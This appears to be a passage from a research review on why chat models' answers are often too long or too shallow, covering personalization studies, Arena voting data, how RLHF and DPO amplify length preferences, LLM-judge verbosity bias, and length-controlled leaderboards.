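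Asking the user more questions generally went with a better fit (a correlation of 0.445), but it did not always help. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions, asking more improved the fit on social questions and worsened it in mathematics and science. Adapting to the user also made the models somewhat less accurate. They answered 65.2% of questions correctly without information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking.

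The main results combine all the preferences into one score, so they don't show whether models were better at discovering how much detail users wanted than, say, what tone they wanted. Real users might also volunteer more information than the simulated ones did, or lose patience sooner.

### Remembering the user

A user who tells a chatbot that they prefer short answers might expect it to remember a month later. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow preferences from much earlier in a conversation history. They created 100 fictional users with 1,300 preferences and placed unrelated chats between the preference and the final question. Some users stated their preference directly, while others hinted at it through complaints or experiences spread over several chats.

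Models followed users' preferences less well when users had only hinted at them and when the history was longer. Adding unrelated chats after the preference did more harm than spreading the same amount of text through the history. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped. For the longest histories, searching for the relevant passages and showing them to the model again worked better.

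These preferences were mostly about tastes, such as food. A food preference matters only when the user asks about food, but a preference for short answers applies to every reply. A model would therefore need to recall it without a cue from the topic. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that it could be difficult in a long history.

Remembering facts about a user helps only if the model can tell which of them matter. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that models often inferred too much about users from real chat histories. A model could record that a user was learning French after a single request for a translation. They then asked people and models which recorded attributes should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each person chose about 20%, while the models chose 40% to 60%. Only 37% of the attributes Claude Sonnet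 4.6 chose were ones that most of the people considered relevant.

Tailoring an answer to an irrelevant user attribute can make it longer without adding useful detail. A small Qwen model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the explanation could be connected to creative processes. After further training on human judgments, it no longer treated creativity as relevant, since a basic definition didn't need to change.

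Even when Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the attributes that people had judged relevant, human raters considered 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it. Some answers mentioned the user's interests at the start but didn't change the explanation that followed. LLM judges gave the personalized answers higher ratings than people did, so automated tests are likely to overstate how well models adapt.

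This result looks worse than the one for ExPerT, where adapting answers raised satisfaction by about 0.4 points. The difference may come from what the models were told and who rated the answers. ExPerT gave the models one attribute directly relevant to depth, with instructions on how to use it, and people rated answers to their own questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a mix of interests, habits and background facts, and their raters judged what would suit someone else.

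## What lengths do people prefer, and do longer answers serve them?

Adapting length to the user is worthwhile only if users want different lengths. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where voters compare two answers and choose the better one, declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 128,317 of these comparisons to estimate what voters value. The comparisons were in English, covered 105 models and came from mid-2024 and mid-2025.

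### How much length is worth in a vote

Longer answers could win because they contain fewer mistakes or come from better models. To separate these causes, the researchers had an LLM judge, GLM-5.2, score every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. They then fitted a statistical model in which an answer's appeal depends on its accuracy, 13 features of its style (including length), the model that wrote it, the prompt and the voter's own tastes. If one answer has d more appeal than another, and the voter doesn't reject both, its chance of winning is:

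win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

For a voter with average tastes and an average prompt, making one of two equally appealing answers a standard deviation longer raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The extra length adds 0.39 to the answer's appeal, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.39)) = 60%. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, so adding one standard deviation multiplies an answer's length by a fixed ratio. A tenth of the answers had about 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had about 1,700 or more, which implies a ratio of roughly three.

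Accuracy mattered more than length, but mainly when an answer was bad. An answer with an accuracy score of 7 beat an otherwise identical one with a score of 3 in 73% of cases. A perfect answer beat one with a score of 7, which allows for a minor error, in only 57%. The average voter therefore valued tripling the length slightly more than removing a minor error.

The appeal of extra length also depended on the prompt. The researchers gave each prompt three scores, based on patterns in its text that predict which features the winning answers have. An increase of one standard deviation in the second score raises the appeal of extra length from 0.39 to 0.65 and the win rate from 60% to 66%. A decrease of the same size lowers them to 0.13 and 53%.

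Individual tastes vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.30. A voter whose value falls below zero prefers the shorter answer. On an average prompt, zero is 0.39 / 0.30 = 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, and about a tenth of a bell curve lies below that point. The paper reports 9%, presumably from unrounded figures. The same calculation for the other two kinds of prompt gives very different shares:

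| Second prompt score | Average appeal of extra length | Win rate of the longer answer | Voters who prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.13 | 53% | 33% |
| Average | 0.39 | 60% | 10% |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.65 | 66% | 2% |

On some prompts, about a third of voters would choose the shorter answer, so the 9% figure doesn't describe a fixed group of people who like brevity. A model trained on everyone's pooled votes could easily fail to learn these voters' preference.

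The figure also doesn't show how many people find chatbots' answers too long. The statistical model assumes that each tripling of length changes an answer's appeal by the same amount, so a voter either always wants more or always wants less. But users often want a particular amount. The model can't represent the nurse who wants 200 words on antibiotics, because she would prefer 200 words to both 60 and 600.

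### What knowing the user adds

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how much people would gain from answers chosen to suit them. They collected answers to 4,916 prompts from ten models and simulated 1,000 users, whose tastes they drew from the estimated distributions. As a baseline, every user always received the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average appeal. They compared this with several ways of choosing or adapting the answer:

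| Method | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Choose among ten models' answers, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Give each user one fixed model, knowing their tastes | 55% |
| Choose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 61% |
| Choose among ten models' answers, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| Tell Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's tastes | 68% |
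| Choose among six models' answers, written with and without the user's tastes | 77% |

When choosing among answers from ten models, knowing the user's tastes raised the win rate from 54% to 65%. Part of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, since choosing among ten answers from Gemini alone reached 61%.

Telling the model the user's tastes worked about as well as choosing among models and needed only one answer. The researchers turned the strongest tastes of each of 100 simulated users into up to four plain instructions, such as "Keep the answer short and to the point." Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts for each user. The adapted answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time when judged by the intended user's tastes, but only 49% when judged by the average user's, so the instructions didn't simply make the answers better for everyone.

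However, the 68% is weak evidence about length. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and most of the rest came from emoji, tables and length together. Voters disagree more about some of these features than about length. By the same estimates, 46% dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table. The statistical model also gives an answer credit for a link even if the link is broken. If links had no value to users, stating their tastes would win 61% of the time and choosing among ten models would win 64%.

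No real person voted on these personalized answers. The researchers used the same estimates to create the users and to score the answers, so any error in the estimates affects both. The results also depend on a person's tastes staying the same from one question to the next. Arena links few votes to the same voter, so what looks like a difference between people could partly be one person wanting different things at different times.

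A real service would also have to learn each user's tastes. In the simulation, 40 votes from a user raised the win rate to 60% when the service could choose among ten finished answers. The win rate was 54% when the service had to pick a model before seeing any answers. A service could also let users set the level, an option that most participants in Panigrahi and August's slider study valued.

### Would other users vote the same way?

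Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers who visit the website to compare chatbots, and Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that these voters' tastes may differ from those of other users. People who use a chatbot for work or homework, for example, may want different answers.

The company Scale AI collected votes in a more natural setting, by occasionally asking people who were already chatting with a model to compare two replies. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. A 2,000-token gap is very large, since the average answer in the Arena data had about 800 tokens. The win rates also don't control for accuracy or the choice of model, so better models may account for some of the long replies' success.

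Most of these users were casual voters, with about 60% making three comparisons or fewer, so the preference for longer replies extends beyond Arena's enthusiasts. But they weren't typical of the public, since 89% had a college degree and their median age was 31. Neither platform shows what a nine-year-old or someone who struggles with reading would choose.

Both platforms also show two answers together, which may favor the longer one. If one answer on antibiotics mentions resistance and the other doesn't, the voter can see the omission, which someone who received only the shorter answer might not notice.

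### Length as added value

Voters may choose long answers because the extra text is useful. The accuracy scores in the Arena study don't rule this out, because GLM-5.2 was told to ignore helpfulness and length. "Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing" and a full account of the main drug classes could both score 10, although the nurse would learn much more from the second. Some of the 60% win rate could reflect a preference for more information rather than more words.

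Arena's own researchers raised the same possibility in an earlier analysis, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length influenced votes more than headers, lists or bold text did. But they warned that length may correlate with quality, as when a model shows its working on a reasoning question. Removing all of length's effect from a ranking could then penalize a model for a good explanation.

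The variation between prompts also fits this reading. Longer answers win 53% of the time on one kind of prompt in the table and 66% on the other, but their advantage should be about the same everywhere if voters rewarded length automatically. However, voters may rely on length more when they find the content hard to judge, which would also produce differences between prompts.

Studies of messages to doctors suggest that extra text helps most when a reply is very short. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, asked 30 people to rate replies to real patients' questions. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, or about 40 words, and their average satisfaction score was 3.05 out of 5. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and scored 3.96 on average.

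Longer replies from clinicians scored higher, but among the AI replies the link with length was weaker and could have been due to chance. We would expect this if going from 40 words to 100 adds something patients need, while going from 240 to 300 adds little. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups of replies differed in authorship as well as length, and the raters weren't the patients who asked the questions.

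A larger survey found a smaller preference. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 people, nearly all of them patients of one US health system, replies to three invented patient messages. Replies by GPT-3.5 scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, on a five-point scale, than replies by physicians. The GPT-3.5 replies tended to be longer and more detailed, but they probably also seemed more empathetic. They scored 0.28 points higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for feeling cared for, so tone or apparent effort may have mattered at least as much as the added information.

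### Length as a misleading sign of quality

People may also take length as evidence that an answer is good, especially when they can't check its content. One result from Scale AI points in this direction. Users favored slower-loading replies even after the analysis controlled for length, formatting and the model's overall strength. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay, which adds no information, as a sign of more careful thought, though something else about the slow replies could explain the result.

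In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two responses they trusted more. Many chose the objectively lower-quality response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested length most directly, by varying the explanation while keeping the model's answer the same. The study gave 179 people 40 questions each, along with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Some questions were multiple choice, on subjects such as physics and history, and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

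Participants saw one of three lengths of explanation. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The next gave a reason in as few words as possible. The longest was close to the model's default length, because the researchers set no limit.

| Model | Answer only | Short reason | Unrestricted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 words | 34 words | 115 words |
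| PaLM 2 | 9 words | 24 words | 64 words |
| GPT-4o, small version | 9 words | 24 words | 95 words |

The lengths are medians, with the 9 words calculated across all three models. Each increase in length made participants more confident that the answer was right. That would have been useful if their confidence had risen mainly for correct answers, so the researchers also measured how well participants told correct answers from incorrect ones.

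The measure is the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. Participants scored 0.57 when they saw only the answer and 0.54 when they saw the longest explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. In a related test, the probabilities that the models had assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities thus contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations didn't convey it to readers.

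Long explanations may still be useful to some people. Most participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects and usually accepted the model's answer. One short explanation in the study gave the right answer to a physics question but a wrong reason, that velocity "is conserved in collisions" (momentum is). A physicist would notice the mistake and would have more to check in a longer explanation. But participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at telling when the model was right.

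Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, including many that were hard for the models. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. With a newer model that is nearly always right, the extra confidence would usually be justified, though still misplaced when the model is wrong.

Length doesn't always make an answer more convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 experiment with about 400 people, the average length of the assistant's answers did not predict how much it persuaded them. But the researchers hadn't set out to vary length, and tailoring answers to the user added only 21 words, while the short and long explanations in the confidence study differed by 40 to 80 words.

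### Do wordy explanations help people learn?

A vote or a confidence rating records what someone thinks when they read an answer, not whether it helped them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answers helped by teaching people a skill. Learners had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit using as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as it can. With eight possible faults, an even split always leaves four, while a split of one and seven may leave seven.

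The study compared three groups of learners, 144 people after exclusions. All of them practiced with feedback. One group got no explanations, another read explanations by DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the third read brief ones by human experts. The learners then chose which test to run first in each of 15 new problems, which involved circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

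The two kinds of explanation differed greatly in length. The experts took 38 words to explain how to choose a test, telling readers to compare the sizes of the two groups that each test would produce and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. Claude's version took about 320 words. It introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", explained how to apply each one, and ended by restating the benefits of an even split.

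Neither kind of explanation significantly affected the learners overall on any of the three types of problem. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Those in this group who had read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had practiced without explanations. Those who had read the models' explanations did no better than those who had practiced without them.

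Ai and colleagues think the longer explanations took more effort to understand than the problems took to solve. That is plausible, but the study can't show that length was the cause, because the two versions also differed in vocabulary and structure. The benefit of the brief explanations is also uncertain. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis that found it, the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

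LLM judges had nonetheless rated the models' explanations highly. Their scoring criteria included depth and level of detail as well as accuracy and helpfulness, which gave longer texts an advantage. The judges rated these explanations above ones that a model wrote with less help and, on other tasks, above templates from earlier teaching studies. They used the experts' brief texts as reference answers, so the ratings don't show whether they would have rated Claude's 320 words above the experts' 38. They could also miss serious mistakes. The three judges gave scores of 6, 8 and 9 out of 10 to one explanation with a basic error in its method.

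The paper reports no similar benefit from the experts' texts for the 88 learners who started out less well. The 38-word version doesn't explain why an even split is best, which may suit someone who already nearly understands the idea. A beginner might need an example with eight suspects, which would take a longer explanation than the experts gave, though not necessarily the one Claude wrote.

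## How does training on preferences make answers longer?

Arena's voters only mildly favor longer answers, but RLHF can amplify a mild preference enough to make a chat model much wordier. The preference can grow both when a reward model learns from the votes and when the chat model learns to maximize the reward.

### How a reward model learns to value length

Preference data record only which of two answers won, while RLHF needs a score for every answer. Developers usually get from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and predicts how often A beats B:

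P(A beats B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

As with appeal in the Arena estimates, the prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, 88%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how developers fit this formula. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs r. Each pair in the data then has a loss:

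loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss is as small as possible. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance, and 1.31 if that chance was 27%.

Nobody tells the reward model to look at length. But suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs that are otherwise equal. The average loss is smallest if the model predicts exactly 60%, which takes a gap of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 in favor of the longer answer. The reward therefore acquires a length term:

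r = (everything else the model has learned to value) + w × length

For Arena's voters, the estimate by Fradkin and colleagues corresponds to a w of 0.39 per standard deviation of length, or roughly per tripling.

Reward models can also rely on length more than the votes justify. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preference data:

| Data | Where the preferences came from | Pairs won by the longer answer | Correlation of reward with length |
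|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Pairs a model wrote to be good and bad | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The last column compares eight answers to the same question. On WebGPT, longer answers had won only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet the reward followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most training pairs. The predictions were confident for a small share of pairs, in which the longer answer had usually won, and those that were confident but wrong mostly favored the longer answer. The models seem to have learned length easily but had difficulty learning whatever decided the other pairs.

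When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. But the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Developers next train the chat model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as:

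average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, and β sets how much it counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. The best possible model under this goal gives each answer the probability:

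new probability = original probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

new odds = original odds × e^(reward gap / β)

If two answers to the antibiotics question differ only in length, and one is a standard deviation longer, a reward based on the Arena voters' preferences is 0.39 higher for the longer answer. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.39 / 0.1) = e^3.9, or about 49. A model that wrote the two equally often before training would write the longer one 98% of the time afterwards, although voters chose it only 60% of the time.

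| β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | How often the model writes it, if originally 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 49 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model would write the longer answer as often as voters chose it. Smaller values make it write the more popular answer more often than voters chose it, much as someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should call heads every time.

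Writing longer answers also lets a model earn more reward while diverging little from the original model. The divergence adds up over the tokens where the two models' probabilities differ. If the new model makes the end marker less likely and otherwise continues as the original would have, the two differ only at the points where the answer might have stopped. To become more accurate, the model would probably have to change many more of its choices.

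DPO has the same goal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it also pushes the model towards verbosity if the chosen answers are usually longer.

### Why real models move less far

Training rarely reaches the endpoint that the formula describes. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04. At that value, the formula predicts that a preference for length of 0.39 would raise the odds of an answer three times as long about 17,000-fold, but their models' answers became only 1.3 to 2.3 times as long.

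One reason is that the formula multiplies the original odds. If the original model wrote the longer answer once in a thousand attempts, a factor of 49 raises that only to about 5%. Training also uses answers the model writes, so it can't reward a kind of answer that never appears. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps.

Extra words also add less reward as an answer gets longer. If each tripling of length adds the same reward, going from 100 words to 300 adds as much as going from 300 to 900. The extra text may lower the part of the reward that doesn't depend on length by making the answer less clear or introducing mistakes.

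A larger β should keep the model closer to its original length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β to 0.12, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but length hardly changed on the other two datasets.

### How much of the improvement was length?

Singhal and colleagues then asked how much of the reward their models gained in RLHF came from writing longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the gain came from the shift toward longer answers.

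| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The effect was smaller on Stack, partly because answers there were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed.

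For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the original average. Training on this formula produced nearly the same win rates as training on the reward model.

The win rates came from LLM judges, which may favor length, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons with the original model. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other empty ways of adding words, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The experiments used small Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and later reward models may have learned more than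 theirs.

### What happens to people who want something else

The calculations so far treat voters as if they agreed. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when votes depend on information missing from its input, such as who was voting. They proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

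Suppose equal numbers of children, nurses and microbiologists vote on three answers to the bare antibiotics question: an 80-word answer written for children, a 200-word one for nurses and a 500-word one for microbiologists. Each group prefers its own answer, and the nurses prefer the 500-word answer to the 80-word one.

| Choice | Children | Nurses | Microbiologists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
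| 200 or 80 words | 80 | 200 | 200 | 200 wins two thirds |
| 200 or 500 words | 200 | 200 | 500 | 200 wins two thirds |
| 500 or 80 words | 80 | 500 | 500 | 500 wins two thirds |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives 200 words a reward about 0.47 higher than 500 words, and 500 words a reward about 0.47 higher than 80 words. If β is 0.1 and the model originally wrote all three lengths equally often, the optimal policy is to write 200 words 99% of the time. Children and microbiologists would then almost never get the length they voted for. More votes of the same kind would only reinforce this default.

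Votes show how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly, so such a reward can differ from the average taste it is often said to represent. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users vote against seeing information about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to omit it. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the minority. In the same way, a slight preference for extra detail among most voters can outweigh the needs of people who can't follow a long answer. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) similarly points out that, in rankings, a single Bradley–Terry fit treats the difference between users who want concise answers and users who want detailed ones as noise.

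The problem arises only when the prompt doesn't reveal what the user needs. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to score short answers higher when the user says "I'm nine". If the prompt contains only the question, each answer gets the same score for everyone, including the roughly one in ten Arena voters who would prefer the shorter answer.

### Judges that liked length more than people did

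Human votes are expensive, so developers also use LLM judges to produce preference data. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the cost of an LLM comparison at about $0.05, a fifteenth of what a human rater costs, in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. If the judges favor length more than people do, their data will make the length term larger.

Saito and colleagues first had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to the same three creative writing prompts. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers then used a public dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of conversations.

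People also tended to prefer longer answers in this dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured this imbalance with a score that is 0 when a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

### How leaderboards added pressure

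Developers also wanted their models to rank well, and AlpacaEval, a popular ranking, rewarded length. It has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily change the result by telling the model how much detail to give. GPT-4 Turbo wins 50% of the time against itself by definition, but it won 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

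To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model term + length term + instruction term)))

length term = φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / s)

The model term represents the model's general quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the length term, φ measures how strongly length affected the verdicts, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off at 1, each further increase in length adds less.

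The corrected score is the win rate that the formula predicts with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose φ is 1 and a model is no better than the baseline, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, which gives a win rate of 68%. The corrected score is 50%.

The length correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, but this doesn't show that the correction removed the bias, because Arena's voters favor longer answers too. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a small Llama model's corrected score still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

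The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. It could also have happened unintentionally, if developers kept whichever version of a model scored best.

Arena applied a similar correction to human votes in August 2024, which it calls style control. The analysis in which Arena's researchers found that length influenced votes most, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to a Bradley–Terry model. It measured the difference in length relative to the total:

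(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Under this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens are almost equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart. The length coefficient was 0.249, eight times the next largest. After all the corrections, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) corrected the ranking of Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, for length, formatting and language. Thirty-six of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with other benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking reflected capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

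### Do judges still favor longer answers?

More recent tests suggest that judges no longer all treat length the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

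| Judge | Padding score | Padding score when told to reason first | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

Three judges favored padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked it down. All five usually identified when a longer answer was more complete. Asking judges to reason step by step often makes their verdicts more accurate, but here it made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favor padding too.

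Claude's −0.12 amounts to a difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence of a real bias against the expanded answers. The test was also flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so a judge that chose the longer answer was choosing the original. The paper appeared in April 2026, but Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a standard set of 2,391 comparisons, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. The judges included all five of Soumik's models, or versions of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation was 0.0025. The contrast with Soumik's results may come from the pairs of answers. Soumik's were designed to differ in little but length,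 while answers in an ordinary comparison also differ in quality, which a judge can use to decide between them. A judge could also reward useful detail and punish padding, so that the two effects cancel out in the correlation.

Some of the newest language models seem to penalize padding when they judge answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other. Earlier versions of this test padded only the worse answer, so they couldn't detect a bias against padding. When the researchers padded the better answer instead, all five judges decided against it often enough to count as biased. This may be partly justified, since padding makes a clear answer less clear. The researchers also told the judges to ignore length,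 which a developer collecting preference data might not do.

Two other papers report similar results. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-5 gave lower scores to customer service agents that wrote more, even after the analysis accounted for differences between agents and types of complaint. Some of those conversations may have been long because they were going badly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models chose a correct solution to a math problem less often when it was wordy, while an older one chose it more often.

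### What keeps answers long now?

A general preference for padding among judges is therefore less likely to explain wordiness in models from 2026 than in those from 2023 and 2024. This preference may persist where developers use older or smaller judges, or ask judges to reward thoroughness. Judges can also encourage length indirectly by favoring formatting. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and bold text to the same content in plain prose, while two human raters preferred them only slightly.

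Training on human votes can still make answers longer. In the French data, which run to July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the model, formatting and language. That raises an even chance of winning only to 52%, and they note that the longer answer may win because it is more complete. But at β = 0.1, a model trained to the optimum would have its odds of writing the longer answer multiplied by 1.083^10, or about 2.2. If the two answers were equally likely before training, it would then write the longer one 69% of the time.

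Models can also learn answer length from other models' answers. Vicuna, the small model whose answers Saito and colleagues used, learned from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, so it could pick up ChatGPT's habits without being trained on preference votes itself. The example answers a developer chooses have a similar effect. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding more examples with long written-out reasoning improved the model's results in science and math, but also filled its answers with reflection and backtracking that didn't suit ordinary chat.

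Later preference training won't necessarily undo a habit of writing long answers. In the formula for the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If the reward has no length term, a model that starts with long answers keeps writing them, because the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from its original behavior. The reward has to favor short answers to make the model briefer.

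Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and programming, may add length for another reason. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO, a common method for this training, has a mathematical flaw that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Much of that text is reasoning, which users of many models don't see. The review found no direct test of whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

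Human votes and inherited habits now seem more likely causes of longer answers than the preferences of model judges, but the evidence is indirect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave padded answers lower marks when acting as judges, yet Anthropic's guide warns that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than earlier Opus models. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train copies of one model on either long or short examples, with votes from either people or model judges, and compare the lengths of their answers. None of the leading companies appears to have published such a comparison.

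## Why are answers often too simple or too thin, even when they are long?

Training that lengthens answers doesn't necessarily deepen them, because a model can use the extra words to mention more topics. The answer can then be both too long and too shallow. Suppose a microbiologist asks how antibiotics work and gets 260 words on eight topics, including the discovery of penicillin, side effects and the importance of finishing a course. Each topic gets about 32 words, enough to mention it but not to explain it. An answer of the same length on two topics would have 130 words for each, and could explain how penicillin weakens the cell wall and how some bacteria resist it.

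The problem of overly simple or thin answers is worse for experts when a model's default answers are written for people with a basic understanding, as GPT-4o's were. But some of the causes don't depend on who is asking.

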